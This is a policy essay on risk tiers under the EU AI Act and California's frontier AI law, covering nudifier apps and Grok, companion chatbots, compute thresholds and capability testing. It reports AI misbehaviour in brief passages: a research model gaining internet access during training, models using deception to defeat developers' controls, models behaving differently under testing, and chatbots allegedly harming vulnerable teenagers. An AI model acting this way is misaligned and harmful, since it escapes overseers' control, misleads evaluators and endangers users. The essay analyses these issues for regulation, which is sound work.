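Nudifiers are apps and websites that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude picture of them. The Act of 2024 did not ban nudifiers or list them as a high-risk use. They had only the transparency duties that apply to image generators, which *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) gives as an example of limited risk. The main duty was to mark each picture as artificial. A label does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her, since they may well know that it is fake. For generators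 already on sale, this duty started only on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudifiers took effect.

The high-risk tier would not have suited nudifiers either. Providers of high-risk systems must make them suitably accurate, and a more accurate nudifier does more harm. So lawmakers had to choose between banning these tools and leaving them to other laws.

Those other laws had a gap. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, points out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mainly deals with how such pictures spread. Criminal law on the subject varies widely between member states. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted the AI Act to hold the makers of the tools accountable.

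The Act's criteria missed apps that make fake nude pictures of people, and this was mainly a rule error because the hazard was known before the Act was adopted. In September 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had used such an app on pictures of them, and newspapers across Europe covered the case. The tools have since become better and more common. In the preamble to its 2026 amendment, the European Union attributes the change to developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems, which would mean that the low tier had become outdated.

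### Grok and the amendment

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, thousands of which appeared to show minors. The two figures may well be compatible, because the first covers only women and a shorter period.

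On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform.

The Commission was slower to decide whether the AI Act needed to change. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* reports that in January Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was considering an explicit ban. In a later written answer, she said existing laws were enough to secure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. In March the Commission told members of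 the European Parliament that it had checked whether systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material would be banned under the AI Act, and had "concluded that they would not". The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) quotes the reply.

By then the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the AI Act, was under negotiation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission's original proposal contained no such ban and that the Council (which represents the member states) and Parliament each added one in March. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole package unless it included the ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

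### What the ban covers

The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing. A provider breaks either ban in one of two ways:

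- It sells a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- It sells a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second of these departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose, which matters because Grok was a general assistant and X could have said that undressing people was never its purpose. In February, France and Spain had proposed banning only systems "intended to" produce such images, as quoted in Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. That wording would have covered the specialist apps but probably not Grok, which caused the scandal.

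Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann feared that a broad ban would punish providers, especially of open-source models, for misuse they could not prevent, because determined users can get round almost any safeguard. The final text partly addresses this concern by treating safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. But providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards and must respond when they learn of misuse. Authorities and courts will decide how much prevention is "sufficient".

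The ban leaves out realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts, such as a fake photograph of a woman in a bikini, so some of the millions of "sexualised" images from January may have been legal under it. The ban also applies only to providers and deployers, and under the Act someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore not breaking the AI Act, though they may be committing a crime under national law.

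A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still accessible in the EU. Most of these sites had therefore not withdrawn voluntarily by the deadline, but one day is too short to judge enforcement.

### Did the tiers fail, or did they work?

The nudifier case can support either view. The Act left a known harm almost unregulated, but a ban was in force less than a year after the public outcry, which is fast for EU legislation.

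Luck had a lot to do with the speed, though. Grok belonged to one of the most famous companies and posted its pictures on a public network, where outsiders could count them. An amending law was already moving through the institutions, and four governments were prepared to delay it. Lawmakers would have none of these advantages in responding to a harm that happens in private, to fewer people and through an obscure product.

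Under the Act's own procedure for such cases, the Commission is supposed to review the list of banned practices every year, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) notes. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators should have used this review, and that they rushed the nudifier ban through the wrong process. A regular review would be a better way to find harms that get little public attention. But the Commission cannot ban anything by itself, because changing Article 5 requires a new law, so victims of nudifiers would probably have waited longer. EDRi also objects that European firms can still export systems that are banned at home.

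### Chatbots

Companies that provide chatbots such as ChatGPT, or "companions" designed to act as a friend or partner, mainly have to tell users that they are talking to AI. A chatbot is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use or it falls under product law, as a therapy app might if it counts as a medical device. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits a vulnerability such as young age, but an authority would have to show that the AI had caused significant harm or was likely to.

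The most serious allegations come from American court filings. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion service, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that behaved like a romantic partner. The service already displayed roughly the kind of warning the EU now requires, a notice that everything its characters said was made up. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

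In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company let the conversations continue. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly give good advice and still do harm elsewhere in a long conversation.

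Official inquiries have established more about weak protection of children than about deaths. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, another companion app, €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks. The same year the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children, but the order was not a finding of wrongdoing.

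We cannot infer from individual cases how often chatbots cause harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. At the worldwide average suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of the 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. So a few suicides among users would come to light whether chatbots made suicide more common, less common or neither.

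There is also some evidence of benefit. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use the app and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show a net benefit, just as the lawsuits can't show a net harm.

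The case for a higher tier therefore rests less on a measured death rate than on the fact that the current duty doesn't match the hazard. Telling a lonely teenager that his companion is a machine doesn't address his dependence on it. If companions were classed as high-risk, their providers would have to look for such problems before release, monitor the product afterwards and report serious incidents. This would also produce the data that nobody outside the companies now has.

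However, putting every chatbot in the high-risk tier would impose its duties on a huge number of harmless uses, because most conversations with a general assistant are about recipes, homework or code. Lawmakers could list only companion chatbots, but people also confide in general assistants, whose providers could truthfully say that they never marketed them as companions. Lawmakers could instead define the category by what the system foreseeably does and whether it has adequate safeguards, as the second half of the nudifier ban suggests.

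Platform law already fills part of the gap for the biggest services. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows for an AI system itself qualifying as such a platform or search engine, and makes those risk assessments the first step in judging it. But the Digital Services Act also sorts services, in its case by size, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app with a hundred thousand devoted teenage users would fall far below that threshold, yet it could be more dangerous to each of them than a search engine.

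### Hazards before a product is sold

An AI model can also do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The EU AI Act did not require the pause.

The reason is in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, or that place a general-purpose model on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A model that a company is still training therefore has no tier. The fertiliser store in West, Texas, had none either, but its owner had failed to make a required report, while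 the Act does not require a developer to report a model in training.

The Act covers some internal use. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose, so a company that built a CV-ranking program for its own recruiters in Paris would have a high-risk system even if it never sold the program. The original preamble is more lenient on general-purpose models. It treats a model as outside the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American laboratory that used a model to write code for its own research in California would have no duties under the Act as long as it kept the model in-house.

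If the company later sells the model in Europe, some duties also apply to the period when it was trained. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout that life. But these duties would never apply to a model that is too dangerous to release.

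California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, goes further. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. They must also report certain critical incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to defeat the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that briefly reached the internet and hurt nobody might meet neither definition.

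There are good reasons to exempt research, since most experimental models are harmless and a university group should not need a compliance department to train one. But the exemption also assumes that people outside the laboratory are safe until the product is released. That assumption holds for a prototype CV-ranker but is weaker for a model that can act on the internet.

### Machinery leaves the directly applicable rules

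The amendment that banned nudifiers also stopped the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to AI in machinery. An AI safety component in a forklift or an industrial press can still be classified as high-risk, but the Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The legislators gave overlap between the two laws as their reason. In the European Union's preamble, they promised a consistent level of protection and did not say that AI in machinery was less dangerous than they had thought.

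Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a person and doesn't trigger the emergency brake, leaving no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the Act already had ways of avoiding duplicate paperwork and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. Meanwhile, they argue, manufacturers will rely on technical standards, which can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

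The critics are right about the paperwork, because the amendment's preamble lists three provisions that let firms combine their procedures. Their complaint that workers' position will be uncertain until 2028 is weaker. The high-risk rules for lifts, toys and other products do not apply until then either, so if the Commission acts on time, machinery will not be covered later than those products. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve.

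The greater risk is that the Commission will be late, as it was with its guidelines on high-risk systems, or that some protections will be lost in the transfer. The amendment requires the Commission to reproduce the rules on quality management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and record-keeping, the last of which would help after the imagined forklift accident. The list does not include Article 26, under which employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Workers could lose that right when the AI is a safety component in machinery.

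### Does the high-risk list catch harmless systems?

Many critics of the Act worry more about false positives. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of both overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. If the high-risk tier includes too many systems, lawmakers should shorten the list or redraw its definitions. If the tier demands too much, they should lighten its duties, because even a perfectly accurate list would not fix that problem.

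Legislators have accepted part of the first complaint. The preamble to the European Union's amendment says that the original definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk tier "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". For example, lifts can need an outside safety assessment, so a cautious manufacturer might have treated everything in them as a safety component, even software that decides which lift to send to which floor so that people wait less. Under the narrower definition, such software is a safety component only if its failure would endanger someone. The amendment also means that AI no longer counts as high-risk solely because the product it is in needs an outside assessment for radio interference it might cause.

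These corrections came from consultation and legal argument. Nobody had sampled high-risk systems to find what share were harmless, and nobody could have measured how much harm the duties prevent, because the duties do not apply yet. The critics may be right that the list is too long, but neither they nor those who think it too short have an error rate to support their view.

Firms had an obvious reason to ask for the machinery and safety-component changes, and Ståhl and Romani report sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The rules on nudifiers became stricter only after a scandal. Dam ratings have the same asymmetry, since owners are more likely than people downstream to challenge them.

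### Sorting recorded incidents by tier

A record of harmful AI incidents might show which tiers the harm comes from. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) present the largest such data set so far. They used language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles, grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, and had a model assign each incident to one of the Act's four tiers.

The tier labels are too unreliable to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the model on a set of 2,285 incidents they had built, which another model labelled and two experts then reviewed. On the incidents held back for testing, the chosen model gave the same tier as the experts only 54 per cent of the time, and the other four versions they tried scored between 50 and 53 per cent. The chosen model was right 94 per cent of the time about whether the harm came before or after the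 system's release.

A tier depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, but news reports describe what went wrong. A model that labels systems from these reports may label one high-risk because the outcome was terrible. If it does, a count of incidents by tier will make the tiers look more accurate than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels are not legal judgements.

The incident count is uncertain too. In a test, the grouping method counted 351 known incidents as 476. If it overcounted at the same rate throughout, the true total would be about 40,000. Two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of Chinese news, so the data may be a poor guide to harm in Europe.

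The labels for kinds of harm are more suggestive, though they also contain many errors. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up about 18 per cent, and fraud and manipulation about 12 per cent. These are mostly things that criminals do with AI, and hardly any provider states them as its product's purpose, so a list of intended uses tends to miss them.

Even perfectly labelled incident data would leave out harms that nobody reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a main limit of research based on incidents. People can see a fake nude picture, but an applicant whom a CV-ranking program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. News archives will therefore probably overstate the share of harm from image generators and understate the share from software that makes decisions about people.

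Incident records also leave out systems that had no incidents. As with dams, a large low tier could produce most of the incidents even if the tiers were sorting well. To compare incident rates, researchers would need to know how many systems are in each tier and how much people use them. The EU database will list high-risk systems and those that claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but it will not show how many other systems there are.

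## Does training compute pick out the most dangerous models?

The EU and several American states sort general-purpose models, such as the one behind Grok, mainly by training compute. Compute is a measure of size, like a bank's assets, and a regulator who relies on it assumes that the biggest models are the most dangerous.

### Counting the operations

To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and has it predict each token from the ones before. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. An operation is one step of arithmetic on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. This gives a rule of thumb:

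Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer can check this figure against its hardware. With 4,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, the training would take about 87 days.

This stage is called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. This takes more operations, which the developer has to add to the total.

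Outsiders rarely know these numbers and have to guess from clues such as how many chips a company has bought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

### Where the legal lines are

The EU AI Act counts the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data toward its threshold of 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can move a model below the threshold into the higher tier, based on factors that include its test results and number of business users. It can also change the threshold without a new law.

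California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its compute threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the think tank AEI.

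California has fewer ways to correct its compute threshold. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. They also removed models below the threshold from the bill. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

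### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a law can impose duties from the first day of training. Test results are available only once there is a model to test. A very large training run is also hard to hide, because the developer has to buy thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity from suppliers.

When California's Department of Technology recommends a new definition, the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the definition is to apply (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A definition could have all these good qualities and still pick out the wrong models.

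The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also requires the California Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at developers who are "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A definition that follows the frontier will eventually stop covering older models, even if they are still hazardous. For example, a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is no less dangerous after a better model comes out.

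Compute does have a real connection with ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score, and related the score to training compute:

Capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the methods and data stayed the same while the compute varied. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises the score by about 0.39. For comparison, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. So among models built the same way, one trained with much more compute will usually be more capable.

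### The same ability gets cheaper every year

But developers change how they build models over time. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A developer could therefore reach a given score a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of about threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

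The table shows what would happen at each rate to an ability that costs 10^26 operations today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 1.9× | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family they used to estimate k, Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain to 50-fold a year. The lowest rate in the table is probably too low for the largest models, because Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large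 ones. Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

At any of these rates, a fixed threshold will become outdated, even if every developer reports its compute honestly. California's governor signed the state's law in September 2025. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that required 10^26 operations then would require about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026, barely above the EU's threshold. By each yearly review, the threshold would already be several times too high for the abilities that lawmakers had in mind.

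Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold, but they would have to watch many more developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips also get cheaper, cutting the cost of a given amount of computing about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would make a $100 million training run cost about $13 million a year later and $1.6 million the year after that. At that price, hundreds of firms and universities could afford the run, and it would no longer be hard to hide.

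### Capable models below the line

Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under California's definition, these are not frontier models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, since one model above that threshold is enough, but it would not have to give the state a transparency report for the models below it.

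The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*), which cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, notes that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models having used more. He guesses that the models below the line include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

If he is right, at least one model was in a high tier under Anthropic's rules but outside California's. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its third safety level, which requires extra safeguards against help with weapons such as biological ones. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi agreed with that level. Anthropic may have been overcautious, so this would not prove the model was dangerous. But it would show that a developer's own tests and a compute threshold can lead to different classifications of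 the same model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but does better on a range of tests. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, a score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09. With unchanged methods and their average value of k, a developer would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to close that gap. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have ranked the less capable one higher.

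### Distillation and computing at the time of use

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked answers. That takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, because producing each token takes two operations per parameter. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on those answers adds 3 × 10^23. The EU counts the computing used to generate training data, but even with that included, the total is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

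A distilled model, or student, gets some of the benefit of its teacher's training. That training may have taken 10^26 operations, but the student's own total doesn't include them. The student will usually be worse than the teacher overall but may come close on the tasks its developer chose. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the student's own compute is a poor guide to its ability, so their sixfold figure doesn't cover this way of making capable models with little compute.

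People can also make a model more capable after training by paying for more computing. GPT-5's score partly reflects the computing it used to reason before it answered, and a user can have a model reason for longer or try many times. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a working attack on a computer system in each independent try, someone who pays for 300 tries has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated tries help most when success is easy to recognise, as with an attack that either works or fails. They would help much less with recipes for a pathogen, since the user would have to test each one in a laboratory.

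A model's tier can become outdated even if its parameters don't change. The developer counts the training operations once, but users may later find better ways to run the model, and computing gets cheaper.

### Is compute good enough as a first screen?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and proposed using it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The choice of safeguards would then depend on other evidence. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, criticised this approach the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

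Hooker's prediction has held up well, but Heim and Koessler's argument can hold even if compute is only loosely related to risk, as long as the threshold is low enough that few dangerous models fall below it. Closer testing can correct a false positive by showing that a large model is harmless, but it cannot correct a false negative, because nobody has to test a model below the threshold. If the threshold catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and the tests recognise 90 per cent of those, together they find 54 per cent, and even perfect tests would find only 60 per cent.

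The EU's compute threshold is therefore a better screen than California's, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that the threshold misses. But both laws use compute for more than screening. Crossing the EU's threshold normally triggers the higher tier's duties on security and incident reporting as well as testing.

Those duties are why some critics want the line higher. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, suggest that the gap is much smaller for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sacks is right that a lower line catches more small firms, but how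 much that matters depends on what firms above the line have to do. Running a week of standard tests on a model that turns out not to be dangerous would be a small burden, but keeping a permanent compliance department would not.

Few people now defend a fixed compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says that choosing which companies to cover is one of the main decisions California still faces. The state may come to rely less on the threshold. In November, the governor's office published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of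 California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

### Tiers based on what a model can do

The largest developers assign their models to tiers based on tested abilities, which indicate danger more directly than training compute does. A distilled model with dangerous abilities should fail the company's tests no matter how little compute it took to train, and a huge model without such abilities should pass.

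Some tests are sets of questions or computer tasks, while others measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helped.

Such experiments are expensive, so the groups tend to be small and the results imprecise. Suppose eight of 30 novices succeed with the model and three of 30 without it. The model seems to have more than doubled their chances, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 18 per cent of the time even if the model made no difference. A company could reasonably put the model in the higher tier to be safe or say that the test had found no significant effect, whereas a compute threshold leaves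 no such room for interpretation.

Companies run most of these tests themselves. Outside evaluators run some, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once new models complete nearly every task in a test, the developer knows only that their ability is above a certain level, and has to write harder tasks or rely on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. thezvi agreed with the tier Anthropic chose for Opus 4.6, but thought the company's process for choosing it was "breaking down" and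 might give the wrong tier for a later model.

The other weakness of capability tests is that they come late. A model can be a hazard inside the company while it is still in training, as OpenAI's research model was when it gained limited internet access. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which developers can track during training. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

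A threshold based on loss would correct much of the drift in a compute threshold, because loss reflects better methods and data as well as more compute. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in the abilities that worry regulators most.

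## What would make AI tiers more accurate?

A better measure of models, such as pretraining loss, would still leave some errors in the tiers, and it would not help classify products whose tier depends on their stated purpose. Inspectorates have spent decades trying to find and correct their own sorting mistakes. Some of their methods would work for AI, but which ones depends on how software differs from a restaurant or a dam.

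### How far the comparison with inspection holds

An inspectorate learns something from every visit about how accurate its sorting is. Chicago eventually inspects every restaurant on its list, so if those at the bottom keep failing, the city finds out, though a little late. AI laws mostly attach duties to a tier and don't schedule inspections, so a regulator would have to make a separate effort to collect the results that food inspectors get from routine visits.

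A mistake about software can also spread further. A dirty kitchen makes its own customers ill, but 500 employers may use the same CV-ranking program and reject good applicants for the same bad reason. Food supply chains are a closer parallel. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) describes how meat from one contaminated source can quickly end up in thousands of products sold in thousands of places. But one audit covers every identical copy of a program, and one update can correct them all.

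Software changes faster than physical sites do. A dam will probably be much the same a year after an engineer rates it, but a provider can replace the model inside its product overnight without telling its customers. AI regulators also have few results to learn from. Chicago trained its model on thousands of inspections, while no authority has yet checked any classification under Article 6 of the EU AI Act.

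AI tiers and inspection tiers go wrong for similar reasons, even though the things they sort are less alike. AI providers state the purpose that determines their system's tier, much as chemical firms reported their own distances. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger, as bank supervisors used assets. Tiers also go out of date in both fields.

Budgets can also distort the sorting. Black and Baldwin report that a regulator may define only as many high risks as it has the resources to manage, and that an agency that charges riskier firms higher fees has a reason to rate more firms as risky. Similarly, an AI developer that sorts its own models and hasn't finished the safeguards for its next tier has a reason to conclude that its latest model doesn't need them.

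### Low risk for different reasons

Black and Baldwin studied low-risk sites with the environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland. They distinguish an inherently low risk, where even the worst outcome is tolerable, from a "net" low risk, where the outcome could be intolerable but good management makes it unlikely or limits the damage. They also separate stable risks from those that may change or accumulate. For example, effluent that does little harm to a river when it comes from one farm may kill the fish when it comes from a thousand.

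The table applies their four types to AI, with invented examples.

| Type of low risk | AI example | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent, stable | Program that sends lifts to the right floor sooner | Very little |
| Inherent, may change or accumulate | Office assistant that employers start using to rank applicants | New uses and the number of users |
| Net, stable | Warehouse robot with a separate mechanical brake | Whether the brake still works |
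| Net, may change or accumulate | Chatbot that could help make a weapon but refuses to | New ways round the refusals |

A system of any of these types can end up in the AI Act's lowest tier. Most low-tier systems probably belong in the first row, and examining them closely would be a waste. Black and Baldwin point out that scoring low risks in detail uses up the resources that a regulator hoped to save. A good fix therefore has to take little effort for the harmless majority and still identify systems of the other three types.

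### Random checks of the low tier

An authority can estimate the error rate in a low tier by drawing systems at random and classifying each one again from scratch. Suppose there are 40,000 systems in the tier, and auditors check 300 and find no mistakes. If a share p of all the systems were in the wrong tier, the chance of such a clean result would be about

(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.00994. The auditors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 1 per cent of the systems are in the wrong tier. (Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives nearly the same answer for any large sample without errors.) But 1 per cent of 40,000 is 400, so up to 400 systems could be misclassified even if the audits find no errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 would reduce that limit to 40, but would take ten times as many audits.

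The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every mistake they meet. If they recognised only two in three, the ceiling after 300 clean audits would be about 600 systems. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, has the same problem. Besides the tax returns its scoring formula picks out, it audits a random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the formula. Its auditors miss some hidden income, so the agency adjusts the estimates upwards.

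The tax audits also show that people dislike the burden of random checks. Older audits could require taxpayers to justify every line of a return, and in 1995 the agency dropped a planned round after budget cuts and complaints about the burden. It later resumed random audits in a lighter form that relied more on data it already held.

For AI, the burden would be modest. If each audit took two people a week, 300 audits a year would occupy about 13 full-time staff, and a given low-tier system would be audited about once every 133 years on average. Random checks are useful for measuring the error rate. They are a poor way to reduce harm directly, as the Indian pollution experiment found, because most of them go to places with little wrong. All the environmental agencies in Black and Baldwin's survey used some random inspections.

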